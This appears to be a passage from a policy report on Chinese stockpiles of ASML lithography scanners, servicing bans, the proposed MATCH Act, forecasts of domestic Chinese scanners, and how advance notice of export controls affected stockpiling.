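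The Netherlands has required licences for the NXT:1970i and 1980i since 7 September 2024, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. WinFuture reports that individual deliveries can still get approval. Dutch officials must therefore have licensed nearly all of the 1980i scanners that arrived in 2025, and they could stop approving deliveries without a new law.

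### What a scanner needs to keep running

An immersion scanner gets its light from a laser filled with argon and fluorine gas. Electrical discharges in the gas produce pulses of ultraviolet light at 193 nm but slowly erode the electrodes, so the laser's chamber eventually needs replacing. The light also damages lenses and mirrors over time. Many of ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013, so US officials could restrict some of the parts without Dutch cooperation.

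The scanner also has to align each pattern with the previous one, which the NXT:1980i does to within 2.5 nm, even when different machines expose the layers. This accuracy, called overlay, lets SMIC make 7 nm chips by exposing a layer several times. Moving parts and sensors drift, so engineers regularly measure the errors and recalibrate the machine with ASML's software. A scanner that drifted by a few nanometres could still make simpler chips long after it became useless for 7 nm.

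A fab can stockpile laser chambers, filters, sensors and even spare lens assemblies, if it can buy them and knows which ones will fail. When the supplier leaves, though, the fab loses new software corrections, training, remote diagnosis and the help of engineers who have seen the same faults on many other machines. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, is also hard to stockpile because it degrades in storage. Chinese producers supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist for the two main types of DUV scanner, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

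ASML's machines typically need specialised maintenance about every six months, and AEI reports that ASML often does this work on site in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, cites sources who expect China's immersion fleet to degrade sharply within a year without routine maintenance, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025). Each machine would miss about two services in that time. "Sharply" could mean that a tenth of the machines stop or that most do, which makes it hard to tell how long the fleet would last.

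Chinese fabs have upgraded the wafer stages, optics, sensors and control systems of older ASML scanners without ASML's help, through secondary channels and independent engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. A chip industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies also take consumable parts from one machine to repair others. The Chinese project to build an EUV scanner has hired former ASML employees and buys used ASML parts through intermediaries.

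This evidence makes a complete breakdown within a year unlikely, but it does not show that the fabs could operate without suppliers. They improvised while ASML was still maintaining many of their machines, and an engineer who can replace a sensor may not be able to restore overlay accuracy to 2.5 nm.

The forecasters also have a stake in the answer. AEI wants to restrict servicing and CNAS considers access to these scanners a serious loophole, so both have reason to expect a ban to work. ASML has an equally strong interest in continuing to sell and service its machines.

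### How fast a fleet could shrink

Servicing matters more than the stored machines. In a second hypothetical case, China has 300 working scanners and loses 10 percent of them each year because it cannot get parts. It has 270 after one year, 243 after two and 219 after three, or 73 percent of the original fleet.

Now suppose that it also has the 90 stored scanners and installs 30 a year. The size of the fleet a year later is

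F' = (1 - d)F + n

where F is the number of working scanners, d the share that fails in a year and n the number installed. With 300 scanners, a 10 percent loss and 30 installations, F' is still 300. The stock that was supposed to provide three years of expansion would only keep the fleet from shrinking for three years.

The table shows how many of 300 scanners would still work after three years at other rates of loss, assuming the stored scanners work when a fab unpacks them.

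| Share lost each year | Without stored scanners | With 30 installed each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 257 | 343 |
| 10% | 219 | 300 |
| 20% | 154 | 227 |
| 40% | 65 | 124 |

If CNAS's sources mean a loss rate like the one in the bottom row, no plausible stockpile of scanners would prevent a steep fall. If losses are nearer 5 percent, the same stock still allows some growth. Fabs could also dismantle some scanners for parts to repair the others, but taking apart one in ten each year would itself reduce the working fleet by 10 percent a year, unless those machines had already failed.

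A smaller fleet of scanners would not necessarily mean fewer AI chips. AEI calculates that one scanner could make at most 2.4 million wafer exposures a year, and that a 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen of these require two to four exposures, so each wafer needs roughly 100 exposures in total. AEI also reports that Huawei aims for 1.6 million AI dies in 2026. If each wafer yields only 16 good dies, as one of CSIS's sources estimated, SMIC would need 100,000 wafers and about 10 million exposures. About four scanners could do this at AEI's theoretical maximum, or about 17 at a quarter of that speed.

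Even in the worst case in the table, China would have several times that number. It could reserve its best scanners and scarcest parts for AI chips and let production of cheaper chips decline. The main obstacle would be overlay, since 17 working scanners could not make 7 nm chips if nobody could calibrate them. Huawei also wants to make far more dies in later years, which would require more scanners.

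### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026, would cut off both new scanners and servicing. It would give allied governments, chiefly the Dutch and the Japanese, 150 days to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Its sponsors include the Republicans John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, and Pete Ricketts, and the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim.

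The US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the machines of any ally that did not comply, according to the Senate sponsors cited in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). IO+ describes this step as optional. In either case, the legal basis would be the American technology inside the machines, as with the product rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC.

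The MATCH Act would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China, and the Senate's version would also end their servicing, according to *Lithography War* (2026) by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years of experience in lithography. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 22 April, and supporters later attached it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

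Support for the bill grew in November after reports linked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. But in early December Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the bill was too broad and might not be included in the defence bill. If Congress cannot amend it in time, the measure may be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Gallego still expected enough political support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology, so a narrower version could pass later.

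The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. Its foreign ministry said such measures "are unacceptable between partners" because each country should set its own export rules. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Trade minister Sjoerdsma planned to lobby against it in Washington on 9 and 10 December. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, also said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

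ASML could lose much more than its servicing income. IO+ says critics usually put the servicing revenue at stake at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, compared with up to $9 billion for all sales to China. The company could also face penalties in China, which adopted decrees in 2026 against foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

### Whether a servicing ban would backfire

AEI argues for a ban on servicing because the machines already in China could keep working indefinitely if ASML maintains them, and a ban on new sales would only stop the fleet from growing. AEI would restrict servicing according to what a machine can do, because a rule based on the owner's name would let unlisted fabs maintain scanners that can make advanced chips. CTS proposes a narrower ban, limiting parts and maintenance only in advanced fabs. This would cost ASML less, but fabs that still received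 parts might pass them on.

Critics think a ban would help China build its own scanners. Dassen said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would help China develop competing technology faster. @lithos_graphein argues that the act would leave Chinese engineers free to dismantle and copy a fleet of scanners worth over $25 billion. The machines also produce data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that the fabs cannot see. @lithos_graphein considers this data more valuable than the hardware and expects Chinese toolmakers to get it once ASML leaves.

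Part of this risk already exists. Chinese companies own the scanners, can dismantle them, and already use ASML parts in their EUV project. They would lose ASML's support if they did so more widely, but a ban would remove that deterrent. The claim about machine data is harder to assess because it depends on whether Chinese engineers could extract and understand the data without ASML's help.

A complete ban would also give Chinese scanner makers the customers they need, and there is better evidence that it could backfire in this way. Toolmakers need customers to run thousands of wafers through their machines and report what goes wrong, but Chinese chipmakers have mostly avoided Chinese scanners because ASML's produce more good chips per hour. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes a Chinese executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine".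 Liu (2026) reports in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that analysts thought Chinese scanners would threaten ASML's dominance only if the United States intervened.

Moolenaar answers that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market whatever the United States does. Beijing's policy supports this view, but state support does not force a fab to use a worse scanner while a better one is for sale. A ban would probably hurt Chinese production for some years but also help China replace ASML's machines sooner. Whether the ban helped the United States overall would depend on how long China took to replace them.

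### When Chinese tools could take over

Chinese toolmakers are much closer to replacing foreign suppliers in etching, deposition and cleaning than in lithography. Naura, the largest, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan ($4 billion) in the first three quarters of 2025, up from 6.05 billion in all of 2020. At that rate, its annual revenue would equal about 11 percent of the $49.3 billion that chipmakers in China spent on tools in 2025, though its share of that spending is lower because it also sells other products. CSIS estimated that all Chinese toolmakers had only 9.6 percent of the market in 2023, so their combined share has probably grown considerably.

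Other companies grew even faster. Between 2020 and 2025, revenue rose more than fivefold at AMEC, best known for etching tools, and grew to about 13 times its 2020 level at Piotech, which makes deposition tools. Shi sees signs that the leading companies' profit margins are shrinking as they undercut each other. Many Chinese tools still contain foreign parts. Kevin Kurland, a former US Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that European and Japanese suppliers can replace many of the American parts that these companies can no longer get.

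ASML had 98.7 percent of the world market for immersion lithography scanners in 2024, and Nikon of Japan had the rest. A supply chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* called Chinese lithography tools "still a blank spot". A Chinese fab cut off from foreign suppliers would therefore probably run short of lithography tools first, unless it has stored scanners, as CXMT and YMTC reportedly have.

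In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion scanners. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, citing one anonymous source. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital. Its shareholders are SMEE, an older state-backed lithography company, and Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner since September 2025 and is due to receive some of Aishengna's first machines.

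The planned output is small for "mass production". Reports in July gave a target of five machines by the end of 2026, less than 4 percent of ASML's yearly output of immersion scanners, and 20 by the end of 2027. The Financial Times reported in September that Yuliangsheng planned to make 12 DUV scanners by the end of 2026. The two sets of figures may describe the same programme or count different models. The machine reportedly prints 28 nm features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with several, but nobody has published its speed or overlay, according to Tom's Hardware.

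The forecasts in the table differ partly because they concern different milestones.

| Forecast by | Milestone | Expected date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed sources, September 2025 | Mass production of Yuliangsheng's 28 nm scanner | As early as 2027 | AI Futures Project |
| UBS, a Swiss bank | High-volume manufacturing of immersion scanners | In two to five years, or about 2028 to 2031 | The Next Web |
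| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | DUV scanners made entirely with Chinese technology | By 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial use of Chinese scanners that can make 7 nm chips | 2032 to 2038, with a midpoint around 2035 | AI Futures Project |

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on how long the same work took ASML and the wider industry. The industry took 30 years to go from the first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's commercial 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. ASML sold its first DUV scanner in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. Adding 27 years to SMEE's first comparable machine in 2011 gives 2038.

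The group also judges Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be similar to ASML's 2007 scanners. ASML launched its NXT:1980 series eight years later, and TSMC began making 7 nm chips three years after that. At the same pace, China would launch a scanner comparable to the NXT:1980 in 2033 and begin making 7 nm chips with it in 2036.

These dates are based on a single company's history. Chinese engineers could move faster than ASML did because they know which of its designs worked, can examine hundreds of its scanners and can use AI tools it did not have, but their weaker suppliers of optics and materials could slow them down. The forecast starts from the 2025 prototype rather than the machines reported in July 2026. If those machines match the NXT:1950i, which ASML launched in 2009, the same method gives 2032 to 2035, only a year earlier.

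@lithos_graphein is more doubtful and calls forecasts of 2030 wrong. The account says Nikon cannot get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs even though they are as good as ASML's. But Nikon has to win customers who can buy from ASML, which a Chinese toolmaker would not have to do under the MATCH Act.

CXMT and YMTC's reserve would last until about September 2029 if the companies expand as planned. According to UBS's forecast, Chinese scanners could be available in volume by then or up to about two years later, so the stock might cover most of the wait. Aishengna would still have to grow quickly, because its target of 20 machines by the end of 2027 is less than a quarter of the number of NXT:1980i scanners that China received in 2025. If Chinese scanners handled half as many wafers an hour as ASML's, it would also take two of them to replace one ASML machine.

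For 7 nm chips, the wait is probably longer than any existing stock could cover. In the hypothetical case above, with servicing cut off at the end of 2026 and a 10 percent annual loss, the stored scanners keep the fleet at 300 until the end of 2029. The fleet then falls to 159 by the end of 2035, around the middle of the AI Futures Project's range.

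## How much warning buyers had before each control

Official notice of the main controls ranged from none to about ten months. Imports by Chinese firms surged most around the Dutch controls of 2023, which came with the longest notice, but the firms also bought quickly before controls that came with little or no notice. These cases are too few to show that longer notice caused more buying, and the econometric studies do not isolate stockpiling.

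### Counting the days

Buyers often learned of a control before the government announced it. CSIS dates the first press report of controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to late July 2024, more than four months before the announcement. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024) reports that the US Commerce Department told Nvidia in August 2022 that it needed licences to sell its best AI processors to China. The wider rules followed in October. In early 2023 Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling tools, spare parts and materials because they expected the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to agree on new limits, according to Pan's *Tech war*.

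Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls that March, according to *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan* by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi. The Dutch rule has two rows in the table because ASML could use its existing licences until the end of the year.

The version of the pending MATCH Act that the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) describes would give allies a 150-day deadline. The House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would allow 240 days and let the Commerce Secretary add up to 60 more.

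A blank in the table means no single event stands out as the first sign of the control. Huawei, for example, had been preparing for restrictions since 2018. The table gives a range where a date is known only to the month or a control took effect in stages.

| Control | First public sign | Announced | In force | Days from first sign | Days from announcement | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
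| First Huawei product rule | | 15 May 2020 | Mid-September 2020 for chips already in production | | 120 | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| SMIC's Entity List entry | 6 September 2020 | 18 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 | 103 | 0 | Fortune; Hogan Lovells |
| US rules for all of China | August 2022, for AI chips | 7 October 2022 | 7 to 21 October 2022 | 37 to 81 | 0 to 14 | Hayakawa; Bureau of Industry and Security |
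| Japanese tool controls | Early 2023 | 31 March 2023 | 23 July 2023 | More than 114 | 114 | Pan; Hayakawa and colleagues |
| Dutch tool controls, new licences | Early 2023 | March 2023 | 1 September 2023 | More than 154 | 154 to 184 | Pan; Hayakawa and colleagues |
| Dutch tool controls, existing licences | Early 2023 | March 2023 | 1 January 2024 | More than 276 | 276 to 306 | Pan; Hayakawa and colleagues |
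| HBM controls | Late July 2024 | 2 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | About 155 | 29 | CSIS; Patel and colleagues |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | | 9 April 2025 | 9 April 2025 | | 0 | Nvidia |
| MATCH Act (not yet law) | 2 April 2026 | On enactment | 150 days after enactment | At least 397 | 150 | Office of Senator Ricketts |

The MATCH Act would give buyers the longest warning of any control. If it had become law on 5 December 2026, they would have had 397 days between its introduction and the end of the 150 days given to allies, or 547 days on the slowest timetable in the House substitute. The Senate sponsors also name the companies whose fabs they want to cut off, including CXMT and YMTC, which reportedly hold enough scanners for three years of growth.

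### Whether longer notice led to more buying

The Dutch and October 2022 controls fit the idea that longer notice leads to more buying. China's imports of Dutch tools nearly tripled in 2023, whereas its tool imports in October 2022 were no higher than the monthly average two years earlier.

The other cases fit less well. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped most of its HBM for China in the 29 days between the announcement and the deadline. Nvidia's H20 also sold unusually fast in early 2025, although the licence requirement came without official notice. Buyers had other reasons to expect it. In December 2024, for example, CSIS noted that Ege Erdil of Epoch AI was recommending a ban on H20 exports.

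Some of the heaviest buying came after a control. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, that the October 2022 rules set off a surge in tool purchases once Chinese firms saw how much they could still get. China's share of the big toolmakers' sales rose from about 30 percent to the high 40s. Buyers thus had warning of each new control from the one before it, which a count of the days before a single control leaves out.

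Notice also helps a buyer only if the supplier can deliver in time. Suppose that buyers have N days' notice, a new order takes L days to arrive, the supplier has I unsold units in stock, and it can make r extra units a day. The most that buyers can add to their normal purchases is

I + r × max(0, N - L)

Buyers of lithography scanners had at most 306 days' notice, but delivery took about 18 months, so scanners newly ordered after the warning could not arrive before the control took effect. Buyers could only speed up orders they had already placed or take machines that other customers had postponed. Samsung had spare high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that few customers outside China wanted. A month's notice may therefore have been more useful to HBM buyers than ten months' notice was to scanner buyers.

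There are too few controls, each on different goods, to separate the effect of notice from the effects of delivery times, prices and demand. Governments could also be giving more notice when suppliers have more orders to fill, in which case large deliveries would follow long notice even if no buyer hurried.

### What econometric studies found

Hayakawa and colleagues studied Japan's controls using monthly customs data from January 2021 to December 2023, which offer many more observations than a list of controls. They compared Japan's exports of chipmaking tools to China with its exports to 42 countries that kept simpler licensing, and compared the tools with 27 similar types of machinery that Japan had not restricted. An unusual rise in tool exports to China between the announcement and the start of the controls would suggest that buyers were rushing to buy ahead of them.

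The estimated rise in exports from April to July 2023, before the controls were in force, was small and uncertain. The model's coefficient for those months was 0.191 (standard error 0.112), which means exports were about 21 percent higher than expected (exp(0.191) - 1). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3 percent fall to a 51 percent rise. From August, when the controls were in force, exports were about 75 percent higher than expected, whereas front-running alone would have produced a fall.

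Chinese import records divide tools into ten types, so the economists could look for a rush to buy each type. The table gives their main estimates, converted to percentages. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Imports into China | Between announcement and start | After the start, to December 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese lithography tools, mainly scanners | +143% | -14%† |
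| Japanese dry etching tools | +68%† | -26%† |
| Japanese chemical vapour deposition tools | -32%† | -1%† |
| Japanese physical vapour deposition tools | -46% | -65% |
| Japanese step and repeat aligners | -54% | +411% |
| Japanese ion implanters | -66% | -8%† |
| Dutch lithography tools, mainly scanners | +88%† | +521% |

Imports of Japanese scanners rose before the deadline and then fell back, which is consistent with buyers stocking up before the controls took effect. That explanation fits deposition tools less well, because imports of the two main kinds did not rise after the announcement, even though deposition tools made up 11 of the 23 items that Japan restricted. The jump in aligner imports probably came from older models outside the controls, which Chinese firms could use to make power chips for electric vehicles.

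The Dutch result provides little evidence about what happened after the ban. Hayakawa and colleagues attribute the rise after September to deliveries that ASML could still make under existing licences. Their data end in December 2023, just before that permission ran out, so they could not observe any later fall. Their method also cannot remove the effect of ASML's older orders from China, and even the ten import categories mix restricted tools with unrestricted ones.

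Hayakawa covered a longer period, from January 2018 to September 2023, and 36 exporting countries. After SMIC joined the Entity List, the number of tools the United States exported to China rose 88 percent and their average price fell 44 percent, so the total value hardly changed. Hayakawa suggests that Chinese buyers may have been preparing for further restrictions. But SMIC could still buy tools for older processes and was expanding those lines in 2021, which would also have raised the quantity and lowered the average price.

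Hayakawa also tested for "last-minute demand" by adding a variable for Dutch and Japanese tool exports to China from April 2023. With this variable in the model, the October 2022 rules appear to have reduced Dutch exports, an effect that the 2023 surge had hidden in the first version. The variable shows when exports rose, but not whether the cause was fear of controls, expansion or ASML's backlog.

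Other studies measure the effects of controls rather than earlier buying. *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (Kim and Cho, 2024) found a significant decline in those exports after October 2022, especially in memory chips. World demand for chips was also falling at the time, and firms that had bought early would have bought less. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared the finances of firms on export control lists with those of similar firms that were not. They note that some effects may emerge only as inventories run out, so a control could appear to have little effect while a stockpile lasts.

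The best evidence that firms stockpile against uncertain policy comes from tariffs. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the US Congress could vote each year to end China's normal tariff rates. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* shows that trade rose before the annual vote and fell after the rates were renewed, more so for goods that are easy to store. Because the votes were repeated, it is much easier to separate stockpiling from ordinary growth. Importers reacted even though they saw only about a 4.5 percent chance each year of losing the normal rates.

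None of the studies of chip controls isolates stockpiling in this way. To do so, economists would need to know when each firm placed its orders and when it installed the tools or used the chips.

### The case against delay

Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that slow rule-making is one of the greatest weaknesses of US export controls. Washington and its allies have updated them only about once a year, while Chinese firms are willing to make "bold and expensive bets on short notice". He accepts that stockpiling limits the harm to American sellers, but thinks it also helps China build its own industry, because firms can rely on foreign goods while domestic suppliers improve. He would accept simpler rules if they could be issued faster.

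HBM is his clearest example. He says that massive stockpiling had begun by early August 2024, within days of the first press report in July, and that the rule came four months later. But sources told Yang and colleagues that the extra buying began in early 2024, and CXMT was reportedly buying tools to make HBM by that February. Even a rule issued on the day of the July report would have come after months of purchases.

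Shipments in the final month are a stronger reason to impose controls quickly. If Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in 29 days, each day of delay allowed an average of about 240,000 stacks to ship, enough for 30,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors before packaging losses. An immediate rule might not have stopped all of those shipments, because Samsung could have sent some of them earlier if it had expected the rule.

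Allen's claims about chipmaking equipment look too strong. He told Welch and Schneider that Chinese firms had bought three to five years' worth and would probably buy less within a year or two. Patel replied that previous waves of buying had lasted longer than expected. Spending on the equipment in China fell by only 0.5 percent in 2025, which supports Patel.

### Why governments give notice

Much of the delay comes from seeking allies' consent. If only one country restricts its toolmakers, foreign competitors can take their sales, and CNAS (2026) points out that no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. The United States has therefore tended to adopt stricter rules first and give Japan and the Netherlands time to follow, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The MATCH Act would set a deadline for them to do so. According to People's Daily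 Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise", so his government may be slow to cooperate.

Legal procedure also explains some of the warning buyers had. Japan's government published a draft of its rule in March 2023 and collected public comments before the rule took effect. US officials don't have to seek comments, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual requirement. Their delays come more from negotiation. Allen told Welch and Schneider that the December 2024 package had to satisfy several US agencies, American companies and foreign governments, and that it ran to more than 200 pages.

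Governments also give notice to protect suppliers that have already made goods or signed contracts. When the first Huawei rule came out in May 2020, TSMC was already making wafers to Huawei's designs that no other customer could have used. The rule's 120 days of notice let TSMC finish and deliver them. Patel defended the month's delay for HBM on similar grounds. Nvidia had been able to sell its restricted processors elsewhere during a shortage, but its new products needed newer memory than the HBM2E that Samsung had in stock. The H20 rule, which came without notice, cost Nvidia $4.5 billion.

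Early buying also has drawbacks for the buyers, so governments lose less by giving notice. It ties up cash, and the goods may become obsolete. Huawei's charges for unusable stock and purchase commitments came to about a third of its net profit in 2020, and its stored HBM can be used only with an ageing processor. Stored scanners will still need foreign parts and servicing.

These costs are probably too small to deter a firm that fears losing its supply. An immersion scanner cost about $78 million on average in 2023. At the 3 to 4 percent Huawei paid on its debt, storing one for three years would cost $7 million to $9 million in interest, about a tenth of its price. A chipmaker that cannot expand without scanners would lose far more by not having one.

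### Ways to limit early buying

The simplest way to prevent a final rush of purchases is to make a rule effective on the day it is announced, as the United States did with the H20 chip. This cannot undo purchases that buyers already made because of leaks or earlier controls, and it leaves suppliers with goods they can't sell. It works poorly for chipmaking tools without allies' cooperation, because allies may take months to change their own rules while their companies keep selling.

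The Commerce Department can also restrict sales by writing to individual suppliers. It did this with Nvidia's best processors in August 2022, about six weeks before the wider rules, and in November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China. Sending a letter is faster than writing a general rule, but it binds only the company that receives it and warns everyone else once it becomes public. Buyers may also be able to get substitutes that a narrow letter doesn't cover. Hayakawa found that Taiwan's exports to China in the customs category that includes AI processors rose after August 2022, and attributed the rise to the weaker versions that Nvidia designed for China.

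Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, would rely less on allied consent. He argued in the discussion with Allen and Patel that Washington could apply the foreign direct product rule to foreign toolmakers. This could save months of negotiation. The objection is that the Dutch and Japanese governments also have to enforce the controls on their own companies, and Washington would be asking for their help after overriding them.

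Restrictions on parts and servicing would reduce the value of machines that buyers have already stored, but not of stored chips, which need no servicing. Buyers can also stockpile parts, as Pan found them doing in early 2023, and they can use the MATCH Act's drafts to decide which to buy first. The House substitute lists examples of components that officials should consider restricting, such as light sources for DUV scanners and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place. It would give agencies 90 days to identify the most important tools, up from 60 in the earlier *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

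The frequent updates Allen prefers also have a drawback. They would leave firms less time to exploit each gap, but a firm that expects new limits every few months has reason to keep buying whatever is still on sale.

The House substitute is unusual in addressing stockpiling directly. Before the Commerce Secretary could extend the 240-day deadline by the optional 60 days, officials would have to certify that the delay served national security despite the risk of further stockpiling, and report "concrete and verifiable interim steps" to prevent it. The text does not specify those steps. These requirements would not apply during the first 240 days, when Chinese firms could keep buying any tool that existing rules allowed.
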